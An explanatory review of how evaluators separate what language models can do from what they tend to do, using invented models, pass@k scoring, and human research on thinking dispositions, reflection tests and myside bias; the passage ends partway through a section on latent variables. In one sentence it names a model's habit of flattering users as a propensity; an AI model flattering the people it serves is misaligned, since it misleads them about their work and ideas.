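# Separating reasoning dispositions from capability in language model evaluations

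## Cannot or does not: the question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. Developers judge these models mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report the share of tasks a model gets right. That share depends both on what the model is able to do and on how it goes about the work, such as whether it keeps going when a problem turns out to be long and whether it checks its answer before giving it. Psychologists found the same mixture of ability and approach in human test scores decades earlier, and most of the terms for separating the two come from their work.

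Suppose two models, Gap and Slip, each get 60 questions right on the same 100-question test. Gap never learned the subject matter of the other 40. Slip learned the material for all 100 but works carelessly. It has a 40% chance of dropping a minus sign or misreading a condition on any question, and it submits its first draft. If told to reread its work, Slip corrects three-quarters of its errors and scores about 90. Gap still scores 60 after rereading, because rereading does not supply facts it never learned.

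A reader could not tell Gap from Slip by the score of 60 alone. The pattern of errors would give a hint, since Gap's errors cluster by topic and Slip's are scattered, but a published total omits that pattern. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that a single accuracy figure on a mathematics benchmark does not show whether the errors came from large numbers, long chains of steps, abstraction or something else.

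The difference matters when the task changes. On a ten-step job that uses only topics Gap has learned, and where one wrong step spoils the result, Gap will nearly always succeed. Slip's chance of success is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, which rises to about 35% with rereading. On an exam drawn entirely from topics Gap never learned, Gap scores close to zero and Slip scores 60 again. Anyone who knew only the original scores would have expected the two models to do equally well on both tasks. To improve, Gap needs more training or a reference book, while one line of instruction prevents most of Slip's errors.

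### Capability, propensity and the system under test

Capability is what a model can do. Evaluators measure it by tracking how success falls as tasks get harder. If a model multiplies three-digit numbers easily but fails at eight digits, its limit lies somewhere in between. Propensity is what a model tends to do among the things it can do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, and they prefer the word "propensity" to "alignment" because it is more flexible and less loaded.

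A reasoning disposition is a model's propensity to approach problems in a certain way, such as by persisting, checking or weighing contrary evidence. Slip's habit of handing in first drafts is one. A habit of flattering users is also a propensity, but it concerns how the model treats people more than how it works through a problem. The corresponding traits in people are called thinking dispositions, and what people can do also differs from what they do. Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought* reports that most people can reason through every possibility when told they must, but that most do not do so unprompted.

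Capabilities and propensities also differ in whether more is better. More skill at arithmetic does not make a model worse at sums, but more checking can hurt, since a model that goes over the same answer twenty times may use up its allowance before it reaches the next question. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish propensities by the fact that both too much and too little can cause failure. Their example is a system that assigns staff to tasks. It finds the most productive arrangement when gender and age play no part, but a bias about either leads it to worse ones. A capability test with anonymous staff would not detect this bias.

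Regulators have adopted the distinction. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Union's code of practice for AI requires providers to examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, including propensities such as a tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact).

A single failed attempt is not enough to tell whether a model cannot do a task or does not do it, because failure has many possible causes. A success, unless it was a lucky guess, shows that the model can do the task. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025), a paper on using language models for social science research, lists several causes of failure. The task may be beyond every language model or only the one in use, the model's training to refuse certain requests may interfere, or the researcher may have prompted the model badly. The task may also be broken, which is the most likely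 explanation when a leading model fails every one of many attempts, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

So the case for "does not" depends on getting the model to succeed by changing something other than its ability, as the instruction to reread did with Slip. Even then, the result can be disputed, because the prompt may supply part of the solution. "Check your work" only prompts the model to use the ability it has, while "check the sign in line three" also tells it where to look. Many real prompts fall somewhere between these two.

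Evaluators now seldom test a model alone, which further complicates the question. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools, such as searching files, running code and reading the results. The harness is the software around it, which calls the model, runs the tools it requests and controls when the run stops (Hugging Face, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, 2026). Some engineers reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. Here "harness" covers those as well, a broad usage that Hugging Face also records.

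The harness can create or remove the behaviour under study. If a harness returns every draft to Slip with an instruction to reread it, the combined system looks careful although the model has not changed. A persistent model appears to give up early if its harness ends every run after fifty steps. Anthropic points out that a test of an agent tests the model and harness together. Before evaluators measure anything, Voudouris and colleagues ask them to specify which system they are testing: the bare model, the model with its instructions and filters, or the whole product.

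### Maximal and typical performance

The psychologist Lee Cronbach drew the standard distinction between what people can do and what they typically do. According to Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, he divided the tests that employers use into two kinds. Tests of maximal performance, such as ability tests, measure how well people do when trying their hardest. Tests of typical performance measure, in Cronbach's words, "not what the person can do but what he does". In his example, an employer wants to know whether an employee stays courteous in daily work, when she is not on her best behaviour.

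Paul Sackett and two colleagues later applied the division between maximal and typical performance to work. Performance is maximal when people know they are being evaluated, have accepted an instruction to do their best, and work for a period short enough to stay focused. Everyone's effort is then high, so differences between people come mainly from ability. In typical performance, where these conditions are absent, the differences also depend on choice, effort and persistence. An employer can impose the conditions more or less strictly, so maximal and typical performance are ends of a continuum.

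When examiners test people, they check for effort rather than assuming it is high. The Institute of Medicine's *Psychological Testing in the Service of Disability Determination* (2015) describes short "performance validity" tests, which examiners mix in with the others to find out whether the person is really trying.

For language models, these conditions have to be restated in terms of what an evaluator controls: the wording of the instructions, the limit on text or steps, the number of attempts, and the rule for combining those attempts into one score. Depending on these choices, the same benchmark can measure something close to either maximal or typical performance.

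Anthropic describes two common measures for repeated attempts: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. For tasks whose instructions are phrased in several ways, *State of What Art?* (2024) defines a model's maximum performance as its score under the best phrasing and its average performance as its mean score over all of them. The Italian benchmark *Evalita-LLM* (2025) uses both. The table applies these measures to the invented models, assuming that one phrasing in ten includes an instruction to reread.

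| How the evaluator scores the test | Gap | Slip |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, plain instructions | 60 | 60 |
| At least one success in five attempts | 60 | 99 |
| Success in all five attempts | 60 | 8 |
| Average over ten phrasings | 60 | 63 |
| Best of ten phrasings | 60 | 90 |

Gap's score stays the same, while Slip's ranges from 8 to 99. Two developers could honestly report results for Slip on the same questions and seem to be describing different models.

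The spread between best and usual scores does not measure carelessness directly. The figures for Slip assume that its errors fall at random. A model that misreads the same condition in the same way every time would fail all five attempts and look exactly like Gap. Luck can have the opposite effect and make a model that lacks the ability look careless. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing and makes a new guess each time will be right at least once in five attempts on 76% of the questions. Choosing the best of many phrasings also rewards luck, which is why *State of What Art?* advises developers to confirm the chosen phrasing on new questions.

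### Constructs, correlation and prediction

Every score, whatever the scoring rule, measures performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes performance from competence, which is the possession of a capability whether or not it shows. Competence cannot be observed directly, and neither can a disposition to check one's work. Psychologists use the term "construct" for an unobserved property that they try to measure with a test. Skill at arithmetic, for example, is a construct, and a page of sums is one way to estimate it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which the later literature builds on, addresses how to show that a test measures the construct it is meant to measure.

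Most of the evidence comes as correlations. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores move together. For a group of models that took two tests, each score is expressed as the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the group average on that test. A standard deviation is roughly the usual distance from the average. Multiplying each model's two values and averaging the products over all the models gives r, which ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 the scores rise together along an exact straight line, at −1 one falls along such a line as the other rises, and at 0 they have no straight-line relation.

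Reliability is the share of the variation in a test's scores that is not measurement error. The Institute of Medicine explains that any observed score consists of a true part and an error part. If twenty models take a persistence test twice, with new but equivalent tasks the second time, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.8, about 80% of the variation reflects real differences between the models and the rest is measurement error. A test with low reliability cannot correlate strongly with anything, even if the construct it measures is real.

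Discriminant validity is evidence that a test is not simply measuring some other construct, which here is ability. A test meant to measure checking has poor discriminant validity if it ranks twenty models in almost the same order as a mathematics exam does.

Prediction requires one more tool. A regression is an equation that predicts one quantity from others. Suppose forty agents each attempt 100 office jobs, and the aim is to predict how many each will complete. The number varies from agent to agent, and statisticians summarise the spread as the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Say it is 100, so that a forecaster who guessed the mean for every agent would typically be off by about 10 jobs. Now predict from an ability score:

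predicted jobs = a + b × ability

where a and b are the numbers that make the squared errors as small as possible. If the variance of the errors that remain is 64, ability has explained 36% of the variance. With a single predictor this share is the square of the correlation, so r here is 0.6. "Explained" is a term of arithmetic and does not imply that ability caused the result.

Then add a checking score to the equation:

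predicted jobs = a + b × ability + c × checking

If the error variance falls to 55, the two scores together explain 45% of the variance. The increase of nine percentage points is the checking score's incremental validity, which is how much it improves a prediction that already uses ability. The typical error shrinks from 8 jobs to about 7.4, a modest gain.

The demand for this kind of evidence is old. Hunsley and Meyer (2003) credit the psychologist Lee Sechrest with the principle that a test should beat other relevant sources of information, not just chance. A clinical test, for example, should improve on what a brief case history reveals. In *The incremental validity of psychological testing and assessment*, Hunsley and Meyer also stress that the order in which predictors enter the equation affects the result. Suppose the checking score explains 25% of the variance in completed jobs when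 it is entered before ability, but only 9% when it is entered after, because either score could have explained the other 16 percentage points. An evaluator who reports the 25% has shown that checking scores predict completed jobs, but not that they add anything to ability scores. Even the 9% may overstate what checking adds if the ability test is unreliable, because some of it may be ability that the test failed to measure.

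### Three questions for the evidence

With these terms in hand, the problem of Gap and Slip becomes three questions about real models:

1. Is the distinction coherent? When someone says that a language model could have solved a problem but did not, does the statement have a definite meaning that evidence could support or refute?
2. Can evaluators measure the two apart, with a disposition test that is reliable and is not an ability test under another name?
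3. Does the disposition measure add to the prediction of behaviour on new tasks when ability is already in the equation?

The answers need not agree. The distinction might be coherent but of little use, for example if the most capable models were also always the most careful, so that no test could separate the two properties among existing models. A disposition test might also pass every check on its reliability and independence yet predict nothing anyone cares about. Gap and Slip were easy to tell apart because their errors were stipulated, but real models have gaps and make slips, often on the same question.

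## Thinking dispositions and rational performance in people

Gap and Slip have human counterparts in the pupil who cannot do long division and the pupil who can but writes down the first number that comes to mind. For some thirty years Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, has argued that intelligence tests detect a lack of ability well but haste poorly. With Richard West, Maggie Toplak and others, he wrote questionnaires about thinking dispositions and gave them to students together with ability tests and reasoning problems, to find out whether the questionnaires improved predictions of who would solve the problems.

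### Three levels of mind

Stanovich's model grew out of dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast and slow kinds. In the version that Evans and Stanovich (2013) defend, rapid autonomous processes produce a default answer, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. Slow reasoning relies heavily on working memory, the small store of information that people keep in mind while using it. It also lets people think about hypothetical situations. A driver can brake at a red light without slow reasoning, but needs it to work out whether a detour would save time.

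Stanovich later divided slow reasoning between an "algorithmic mind" and a "reflective mind", both distinct from the "autonomous mind" that supplies default answers. The algorithmic mind holds a default answer back, calculates, and keeps an imagined situation separate from the real one, which he calls cognitive decoupling. Whether slow reasoning starts depends on the reflective mind, which consists of a person's goals, beliefs and standards for thinking. In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) treat the capacity to sustain decoupling as an ability and the tendency to begin it as a disposition.

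Stanovich places intelligence at the algorithmic level because intelligence tests measure maximal performance. Their instructions define the problem and their items have no tempting wrong answer, so test-takers have little to decide about whether to think or how to read the question. Scores then depend mostly on how much a person can hold in mind, how fast they retrieve facts, and how finely they can tell things apart. Dispositions can matter more when a problem comes without such guidance. Stanovich and Toplak observe that people who can define a control group on request may fail to think of one when the need for it is partly disguised.

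So far this is only a classification, and it would be of little use if willingness to think were a by-product of ability, as it might be if people who find reasoning hard learn to avoid it. Supporting the model requires evidence that equally able people differ in how they reason, that these differences are stable, and that they affect how well people perform.

Rational performance also depends on knowledge. Someone who resists a hasty answer to a probability problem still needs some grasp of probability to solve it. A wrong answer can therefore come from not stopping to think, from lacking the capacity to work through the problem, or from never having learned the relevant rule.

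### Two questionnaires

The disposition that Stanovich's group has studied most is actively open-minded thinking (AOT), which the psychologist Jonathan Baron named. It is a willingness to consider other opinions, look for evidence against one's own beliefs, put off a conclusion and reflect before answering. The AOT scale measures it by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "A person should always consider new possibilities", from 1 (disagree strongly) to 6 (agree strongly), with no neutral point. The scorer reverses the numbers for statements like "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness", so that a 2 counts as a 5, and then adds up the answers.

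By 2007 the scale had 41 statements, some borrowed from older scales of dogmatism and openness. The version Stanovich and Toplak now recommend has 13 statements and gives scores from 13 to 78. They estimate its reliability at 0.84.

Need for cognition is the degree to which someone enjoys effortful thinking. Like the AOT scale, its questionnaire asks people to rate their agreement with statements about themselves, and the scorer reverses some answers and adds them up. A person can have a high need for cognition without being actively open-minded. For example, someone may spend every evening on chess problems and never question a political opinion. Stanovich and Toplak removed a statement about enjoying "mind-twister" puzzles from the AOT scale because it had more to do with need for cognition.

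The wording of AOT items affects how strongly scores correlate with religiosity. Several researchers using short AOT scales had found correlations of about −0.6 to −0.7, strong enough to suggest that being devout and being closed-minded were nearly the same thing. Stanovich and Toplak had usually found −0.25 to −0.40. They traced the difference to items about revising one's "beliefs", which made up a large share of the short scales. A religious reader may take the word to mean faith in God, while a secular reader thinks of something easier to give up, such as a preference for a brand of cola. When Gordon Pennycook and colleagues replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation in their data weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak concede that they missed the problem for years, perhaps because everyone writing the items was secular.

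The scale might also reflect political allegiance, because liberals score higher on it than conservatives do. In *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, a newer study using the 13 statements, Stanovich and Toplak looked for cases where liberalism and open-mindedness should predict different answers. For example, they asked about 680 people whether Donald Trump's campaign had staged the 2024 attempt on his life. Belief in this idea correlated positively with liberalism (r = 0.34) but negatively with AOT scores (r = −0.15). AOT scores also correlated more strongly than liberal ideology with success at telling true conspiracies from false ones (0.36 against 0.21). The scale evidently measures more than party allegiance, though these are simple correlations that don't control for ability.

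Both questionnaires record what people say about their thinking, and people may describe the thinker they would like to be. Rewording the questions cannot remove this limitation. A high score is also not always a good sign. Stanovich and Toplak note that someone who reflected without limit would never reach a decision. On their account, more reflection helps only because most people do too little of it.

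### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

To test whether the questionnaires predict good thinking, the group needed a measure of good thinking other than an intelligence test. They used problems from the research on "heuristics and biases" that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and in these problems a common shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, treat performance on these problems as a working definition of rationality, by which they mean choosing effective means to one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence.

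One of their problems concerns base rates, or how common something is in the population. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5% of uninfected people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus?

The most common reply is 95%. To see why it is wrong, imagine testing 1,000 people. One has the virus and tests positive. Of the other 999, 5% also test positive, which is about 50. Only one of the 51 people with positive results is infected, or about 2%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result:

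P(virus | positive) = (0.001 × 1) / (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

People reach the tempting answer by subtracting the 5% error rate from 100% and ignoring how rare the virus is. Stanovich and West class this mainly as a failure of knowledge, since few people work out the method for themselves. The typical person who gets the virus problem wrong is therefore closer to Gap than to Slip. Ability also plays a part. *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998) reports two experiments with more than 900 people. Those who treated the false-positive rate, P(D/~H), as relevant and adjusted their estimates properly scored higher on ability tests and let their prior beliefs interfere less in other tasks.

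Other problems require less technical knowledge. In a syllogism task, people must judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises, regardless of whether they believe the conclusion. The argument "All living things need water; roses need water; therefore roses are living things" is invalid, since something might need water without being alive. People are tempted to accept it because roses are living things, and doing so is an example of belief bias.

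Framing problems describe the same choice in two ways. In a well-known case, officials must choose between two programmes against a disease that threatens 600 people. One version gives the number of people each programme would save, and the other gives the number who would die. Anyone who switches programmes when only the description changes has chosen inconsistently, whichever programme is better.

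In an argument evaluation task, people first say how much they agree with a series of claims on social and political issues, and then rate the strength of arguments about those claims. Experts rate the same arguments. For each person, the researchers fit a regression that predicts the person's ratings from the experts' ratings and the person's prior opinions. Someone whose ratings follow the experts' when prior opinion is held constant has judged the arguments on their merits.

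### What ability leaves unexplained

The group first compared AOT scores with argument evaluation in 1997. Stanovich and Toplak describe the correlation as moderate, and it remained after the researchers controlled for ability. The usual way to do this is to predict both scores from ability and check whether the prediction errors still correlate. Among equally able students, those who described themselves as more open-minded tended to judge arguments more on their merits.

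Four studies with 954 people in all followed the next year. The researchers mostly measured ability by scores on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. In one of the larger samples, of more than 500 students, SAT scores correlated at 0.41 with resisting belief bias in syllogisms and at 0.37 with argument evaluation. The correlations for four other tasks were only 0.17 to 0.24. Other biases, including overconfidence in one's own knowledge, had no notable link with ability.

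Defenders of human rationality suggested that everyone reasons well in principle and that the errors are momentary lapses of attention. Such lapses would occur at random, so a person who made one on syllogisms would be no more likely to make one on statistics problems. The group found that several of the tasks correlated with each other at 0.25 to 0.40. After they removed the part that ability could explain, the remainders still correlated with each other and with the questionnaires. Neither random lapses nor limited ability explains that pattern, which is the best early evidence that something like a disposition exists.

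It is harder to say how much of the variation in rational performance ability leaves unexplained. Stanovich and West (2014) report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and a range of probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks, so intelligence explains about 4% to 12% of the variance in any one task. But a single puzzle is an unreliable measure, because one lucky guess can change the result. When the group combined scores on seven tasks in the sample of 500, the total correlated with the SAT at 0.55, which is 30% of the variance. Much of the apparent separation between intelligence and rationality on single tasks is therefore measurement noise.

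The same data also show that, in Stanovich's terms, ability made more difference when people had to override a default answer than when the default was already right. In a problem devised by Peter Wason, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A has a 3 on the back. Most choose the A and the 3, the cards that the rule mentions. The right choice is the A and the 7, because only an A with some other number would break the rule. On one version of this task, 17 of 214 students chose correctly, and their average SAT score was 83 points above that of the others. The default answer is right when the rule is the familiar one that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. On that version, two-thirds chose correctly and the difference shrank to 36 points.

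Later researchers tested the AOT scale much more widely. Stanovich and Toplak list studies from several laboratories, including one led by West in 2008, in which AOT predicted performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks, often after controlling for ability. The broadest test comes from their group's own Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a battery of 20 subtests that range from probabilistic reasoning to overconfidence. AOT scores correlated with performance on all 20 and improved on predictions from ability alone for 17. That breadth is impressive for a questionnaire, but the count does not show how large the improvements were, and in a large enough sample even a very small one will be statistically significant.

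### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005. It has three questions, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind at once, and does not rely on self-report.

| Question, in brief | Tempting answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| A bat and ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. What does the ball cost? | 10 cents | 5 cents |
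| Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Lily pads double in area daily and cover a lake on day 48. When did they cover half of it? | Day 24 | Day 47 |

The first question needs almost no mathematics. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Anyone who did this sum would see the mistake, but Stanovich and West note that large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard answered 10 cents. These students can certainly add, so they probably did not check their answer, though the test alone cannot prove this for any one person.

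Stanovich's group gave Frederick's test to 346 students in 2011, along with 15 heuristics-and-biases problems, five syllogism items, two subtests of a standard intelligence test, a working-memory task and three disposition questionnaires. On Frederick's test, 56% of the students got none of the three questions right and under 7% got all three. The researchers combined the 15 problems and the syllogisms into one score for rational thinking, then used regression to predict that score, entering ability first. The table gives the share of variance that each set of measures explained.

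| Measures | Added in order of entry | Added when entered last |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and working memory | 22.7% | 7.4% |
| Disposition questionnaires | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 10.8% | 10.8% |

Three short questions added almost 11 percentage points to a prediction that already used ability and dispositions. This is the most striking result for incremental validity in this line of work. The group's explanation is that the test directly measures whether people accept an easy answer, while a questionnaire relies on their own reports. On this view, intelligence tests measure a person's available computing power, and Frederick's questions measure how much of it they ordinarily use.

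The evidence in the table is limited in two ways. The questionnaires, the study's purest measures of disposition, added only about 2 points overall. They added 4 points on the 15 problems alone when entered last, and nothing detectable on the syllogisms. Also, one of the three questionnaires measured belief in superstitions such as astrology, which are beliefs more than ways of thinking.

The reflection test is far from independent of ability. It correlated at 0.40 with the ability measures in this study, and Frederick had found a correlation of 0.44 with the SAT. On its own, the test explained about 24% of the variance in rational thinking, but ability could have explained just over half of that. It was also only slightly better than ability as a single predictor, at 0.49 against 0.47, once working memory was counted as part of ability.

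The reflection test also resembles the tasks it predicts. Many of the 15 problems, like Frederick's three, have a tempting wrong answer. The group accepts that the test is partly a measure of rational thought, but predicting performance on similar tests shows less than predicting how people handle a mortgage or a diagnosis. Some of the 11 points may reflect skill with numbers or familiarity with trick questions, neither of which is a disposition. Frederick's questions are now so famous that many people remember the answers. Researchers later gave reflection tests to language models despite this problem.

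The score on the 15 problems also had low reliability (0.48), so about half of its variation was noise or specific to single problems. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne et al. (2021) ask whether rationality and intelligence are empirically distinct at all, and the results of the reanalyses depend largely on how they treat measurement error.

### Open-mindedness and the search for information

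Most of these studies concern whether people resist a first answer, but Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, studied how long people keep gathering information before they commit to one. Bad estimates often come from stopping too soon. In three studies, participants estimated or predicted uncertain quantities, and the researchers compared four traits that might keep a person searching: actively open-minded thinking (AOT), need for cognition, grit, and the tendency to hold out for the best option instead of settling for one that is good enough.

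Only actively open-minded thinking (AOT) predicted how well people did. People with higher AOT scores collected more information, and people who collected more information made better estimates. The researchers traced this path with a mediation analysis, which tests whether one variable affects another through a third. This goes further than a correlation because it identifies a behaviour, continued search, through which the disposition could improve estimates.

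Grit, or perseverance towards long-term goals, sounds the most like persistence of the four traits, but it did not help people estimate. A readiness to find out that they were wrong did help. Perhaps this is because a determined person who is already sure of the answer has no reason to keep looking. Anyone measuring persistence therefore has to consider what the person is persisting at.

Haran and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the available information helps predict the outcome. When it does not, a longer search only wastes time. All four traits they compared were dispositions, so the comparison shows which disposition matters for this task, but not whether it still matters once ability is accounted for.

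### Myside bias

Myside bias, the tendency to seek and judge evidence in ways that favour the opinions one already holds, seems to have almost nothing to do with intelligence. David Perkins reported the first sign of this in 1985, when he asked people to list arguments on an issue. More intelligent people produced more arguments overall, but intelligence predicted much less well how many they produced against their own side.

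Stanovich's group also found that myside bias was independent of cognitive ability. In one experiment, they told American students that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another vehicle, and asked whether the United States should ban it. Some 78% said yes. Other students read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had the same record and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The figures were real and belonged to the Explorer. Students above the median in ability showed as large a difference between the two cars as students below it. In another study, the group found myside bias on 15 separate issues, and it was no smaller among the more able participants on any of them.

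This seems at odds with the syllogism results, where ability did help people set their beliefs aside. The group attributes the difference to the instructions. People doing the syllogism task are told to assume that the premises are true, however absurd they seem, while people reading about the German car are not told to ignore which country made it. Intelligence, then, helps people set their opinions aside when they are told to, but does little to make them think of doing so. This is another, unusually clear example of the difference between maximal and typical performance.

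One weakness of the evidence is that nearly all the participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the public does. A narrower range shrinks any correlation with ability. The group replies that several of the correlations were zero, not just small.

Another difficulty is that no student in the car experiment has an individual bias score, because each saw only one version. This resembles ordinary life, where people usually can't compare their verdict on a foreign car with their verdict on a domestic one, but it means the researchers can compare only the average bias of two large groups. A modest difference between two such averages is hard to detect, so a null result from this design is weaker evidence than a correlation of zero between two reliable individual scores.

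Myside bias may not always be an error. A person with good grounds for an opinion has some reason to distrust evidence against it, and Stanovich himself has come to doubt that most myside thinking is irrational.

Scores on the actively open-minded thinking (AOT) scale do not predict myside bias, although Baron regards avoiding this bias as the core of such thinking. The three-level model would also suggest that open-mindedness protects people from the bias if ability does not. Stanovich and Toplak review experiments from their own laboratory and others, in which people generated arguments, rated them or judged evidence on climate change. None showed that high scorers were less biased, and Stanovich and Toplak call the overall result "disconcerting". In one study, by Dan Kahan and Jonathan Corbin, liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores were further apart on climate change than those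 with low scores.

They suggest that strong convictions behave differently from ordinary beliefs. Most people could accept that roses on some other planet are brown, but would still resist the claim that left-handed people there are morally inferior. The disposition may not be enough for people to detach themselves from a conviction. Baron's compatible explanation is that the questionnaire records standards that people endorse but may not apply to the views they care about most.

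People who show a strong myside bias on one issue do not reliably show it on another, but some issues quite consistently produce more of it than others. The bias therefore seems to depend more on the belief than on the person. If so, its independence from intelligence is poor evidence for a separate reflective mind, because a tendency that a person does not show consistently across issues is not much of a disposition.

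## Does the human result survive better measurement?

The evidence that thinking dispositions matter in people comes mostly from regressions in which a questionnaire or a reflection test improved a prediction that already used an ability test score. If the ability test is noisy, the regression controls for only part of ability's effect, and a disposition score that correlates with ability can improve the prediction by capturing some of the rest. Psychologists have known about this problem for decades, and Daniel Kahneman wrote about it in 1965.

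### The regression test

As in the example of the forty agents, a researcher predicts the outcome from ability, adds the disposition score and notes the gain in explained variance. A significance test then shows whether chance alone could easily have produced the gain. With one score of each kind, three correlations determine its size:

gain = (r_DO − r_AO × r_AD)² / (1 − r_AD²)

Here A is the ability score, D the disposition score and O the outcome. The product r_AO × r_AD is the correlation that disposition and outcome would have if ability were their only connection. In the study of 346 students by Stanovich's group, with the Cognitive Reflection Test as D and rational thinking as O, r_DO was 0.49, r_AO was 0.47 and r_AD was 0.40. Ability alone would produce a correlation of 0.47 × 0.40 ≈ 0.19 between the reflection test and rational thinking. The actual correlation is 0.30 higher, so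 adding the reflection test to ability explains a further 0.30² / 0.84 ≈ 11% of the variance in rational thinking, as the group reported.

In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) use a deliberately silly example to show how this reasoning goes wrong. More people die in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather increases both. In a simulation of 120 summer days, sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, a correlation of 0.33 remained. Across 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream appeared to predict deaths "over and above" heat in 92%.

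### How a noisy ability test creates an effect

The same thing can happen with ability and dispositions. Suppose that only true ability affects an outcome, and that the two correlate at 0.6. A disposition score has no effect of its own but correlates with true ability at 0.5, so it correlates with the outcome at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The researcher cannot observe true ability and instead uses a test with a reliability of 0.7. The test correlates with true ability at √0.7, or about 0.84, and its correlations with other variables are smaller than those of true ability by the same factor.

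| | Controlling for true ability | Controlling for the ability test |
|---|---|---|
| Ability with outcome | 0.60 | 0.60 × 0.84 ≈ 0.50 |
| Ability with disposition | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.84 ≈ 0.42 |
| Disposition with outcome | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Part that ability accounts for | 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.50 × 0.42 = 0.21 |
| Left over | 0 | 0.09 |

The partial correlation is the correlation between disposition and outcome after controlling for the ability test. It equals the leftover 0.09 divided by √(0.748 × 0.825), or about 0.11, where 0.748 and 0.825 are the shares of variance in the outcome and in the disposition score that the ability test does not explain. By the formula for the gain, the disposition score explains an additional 0.09² / 0.825, or about 1%, of the variance in the outcome, even though it has no effect on the outcome.

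A larger sample makes the mistake look more certain. With 100 people, a partial correlation typically varies by about 0.10 from one sample to the next, so 0.11 could easily be luck, and only about one study in five would find it significant. With 1,000 people, the typical variation falls to about 0.03, and about 95% of studies would find a significant effect. Adding participants brings the estimate closer to 0.11, even though the true effect is zero. Significance tests don't correct this error because they account for chance in who took part but not for noise in the ability test.

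In very large studies, even good tests and weak correlations can produce false positives. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that with 30,000 people, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8, a quarter of analyses would detect an effect that does not exist, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. At a reliability of 0.4, 76% would. Very poor tests produce fewer false positives because they make every effect too faint to detect.

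The same problem undermines the common argument that two scores must measure different things if each adds to the other's prediction of an outcome. Two noisy tests of a single trait will also do this, since each picks up part of the trait that the other misses. If the trait correlates at 0.5 with the outcome and both tests have reliabilities of 0.8, a study of 300 people would wrongly find two separate contributions more than 65% of the time.

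### Correcting for the noise

If researchers know the reliability of the ability test, they can reverse the shrinkage. In the worked example, dividing 0.50 and 0.42 by 0.84 restores the true values of 0.6 and 0.5, which leaves nothing for the disposition score to explain.

We can apply the same correction to the data from the 346 students. If their ability score had a reliability of 0.7, which is low for a set of intelligence tests, the extra variance explained by the reflection test falls from about 11% to about 6%. It disappears only if the reliability was below 0.4. Random error in the ability score explains part of the best-known result in this field, but probably not all of it.

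The correction accounts for unreliable ability scores, but not for abilities that the researchers didn't measure. The students took tests of vocabulary, visual patterns and working memory, but not mathematics, even though the Cognitive Reflection Test consists of three mathematical puzzles.

Structural equation models deal with noise more thoroughly. Researchers measure each construct with several tests, and the model treats what those tests have in common as a latent variable, which in principle is free of the errors of any single test. The method needs large samples. According to Westfall and Yarkoni, when a disposition overlaps heavily with ability, a study needs about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.1, even with a perfectly reliable ability test. If the test's reliability is 0.8, the study needs about 1,600 people, and if it is 0.4, tens of thousands.

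### Intelligence and rationality as latent variables

Burgoyne et al. applied this method to 331 adults aged 18 to 35. Only about half had attended college, so the sample was less narrow than the earlier student samples. Participants took ten tests of reasoning, working memory and attention, and four tests of rationality. One rationality test used problems like the virus problem. Oddly, people who did better on the other tests gave less accurate answers on this one, so the researchers left it out of the model.

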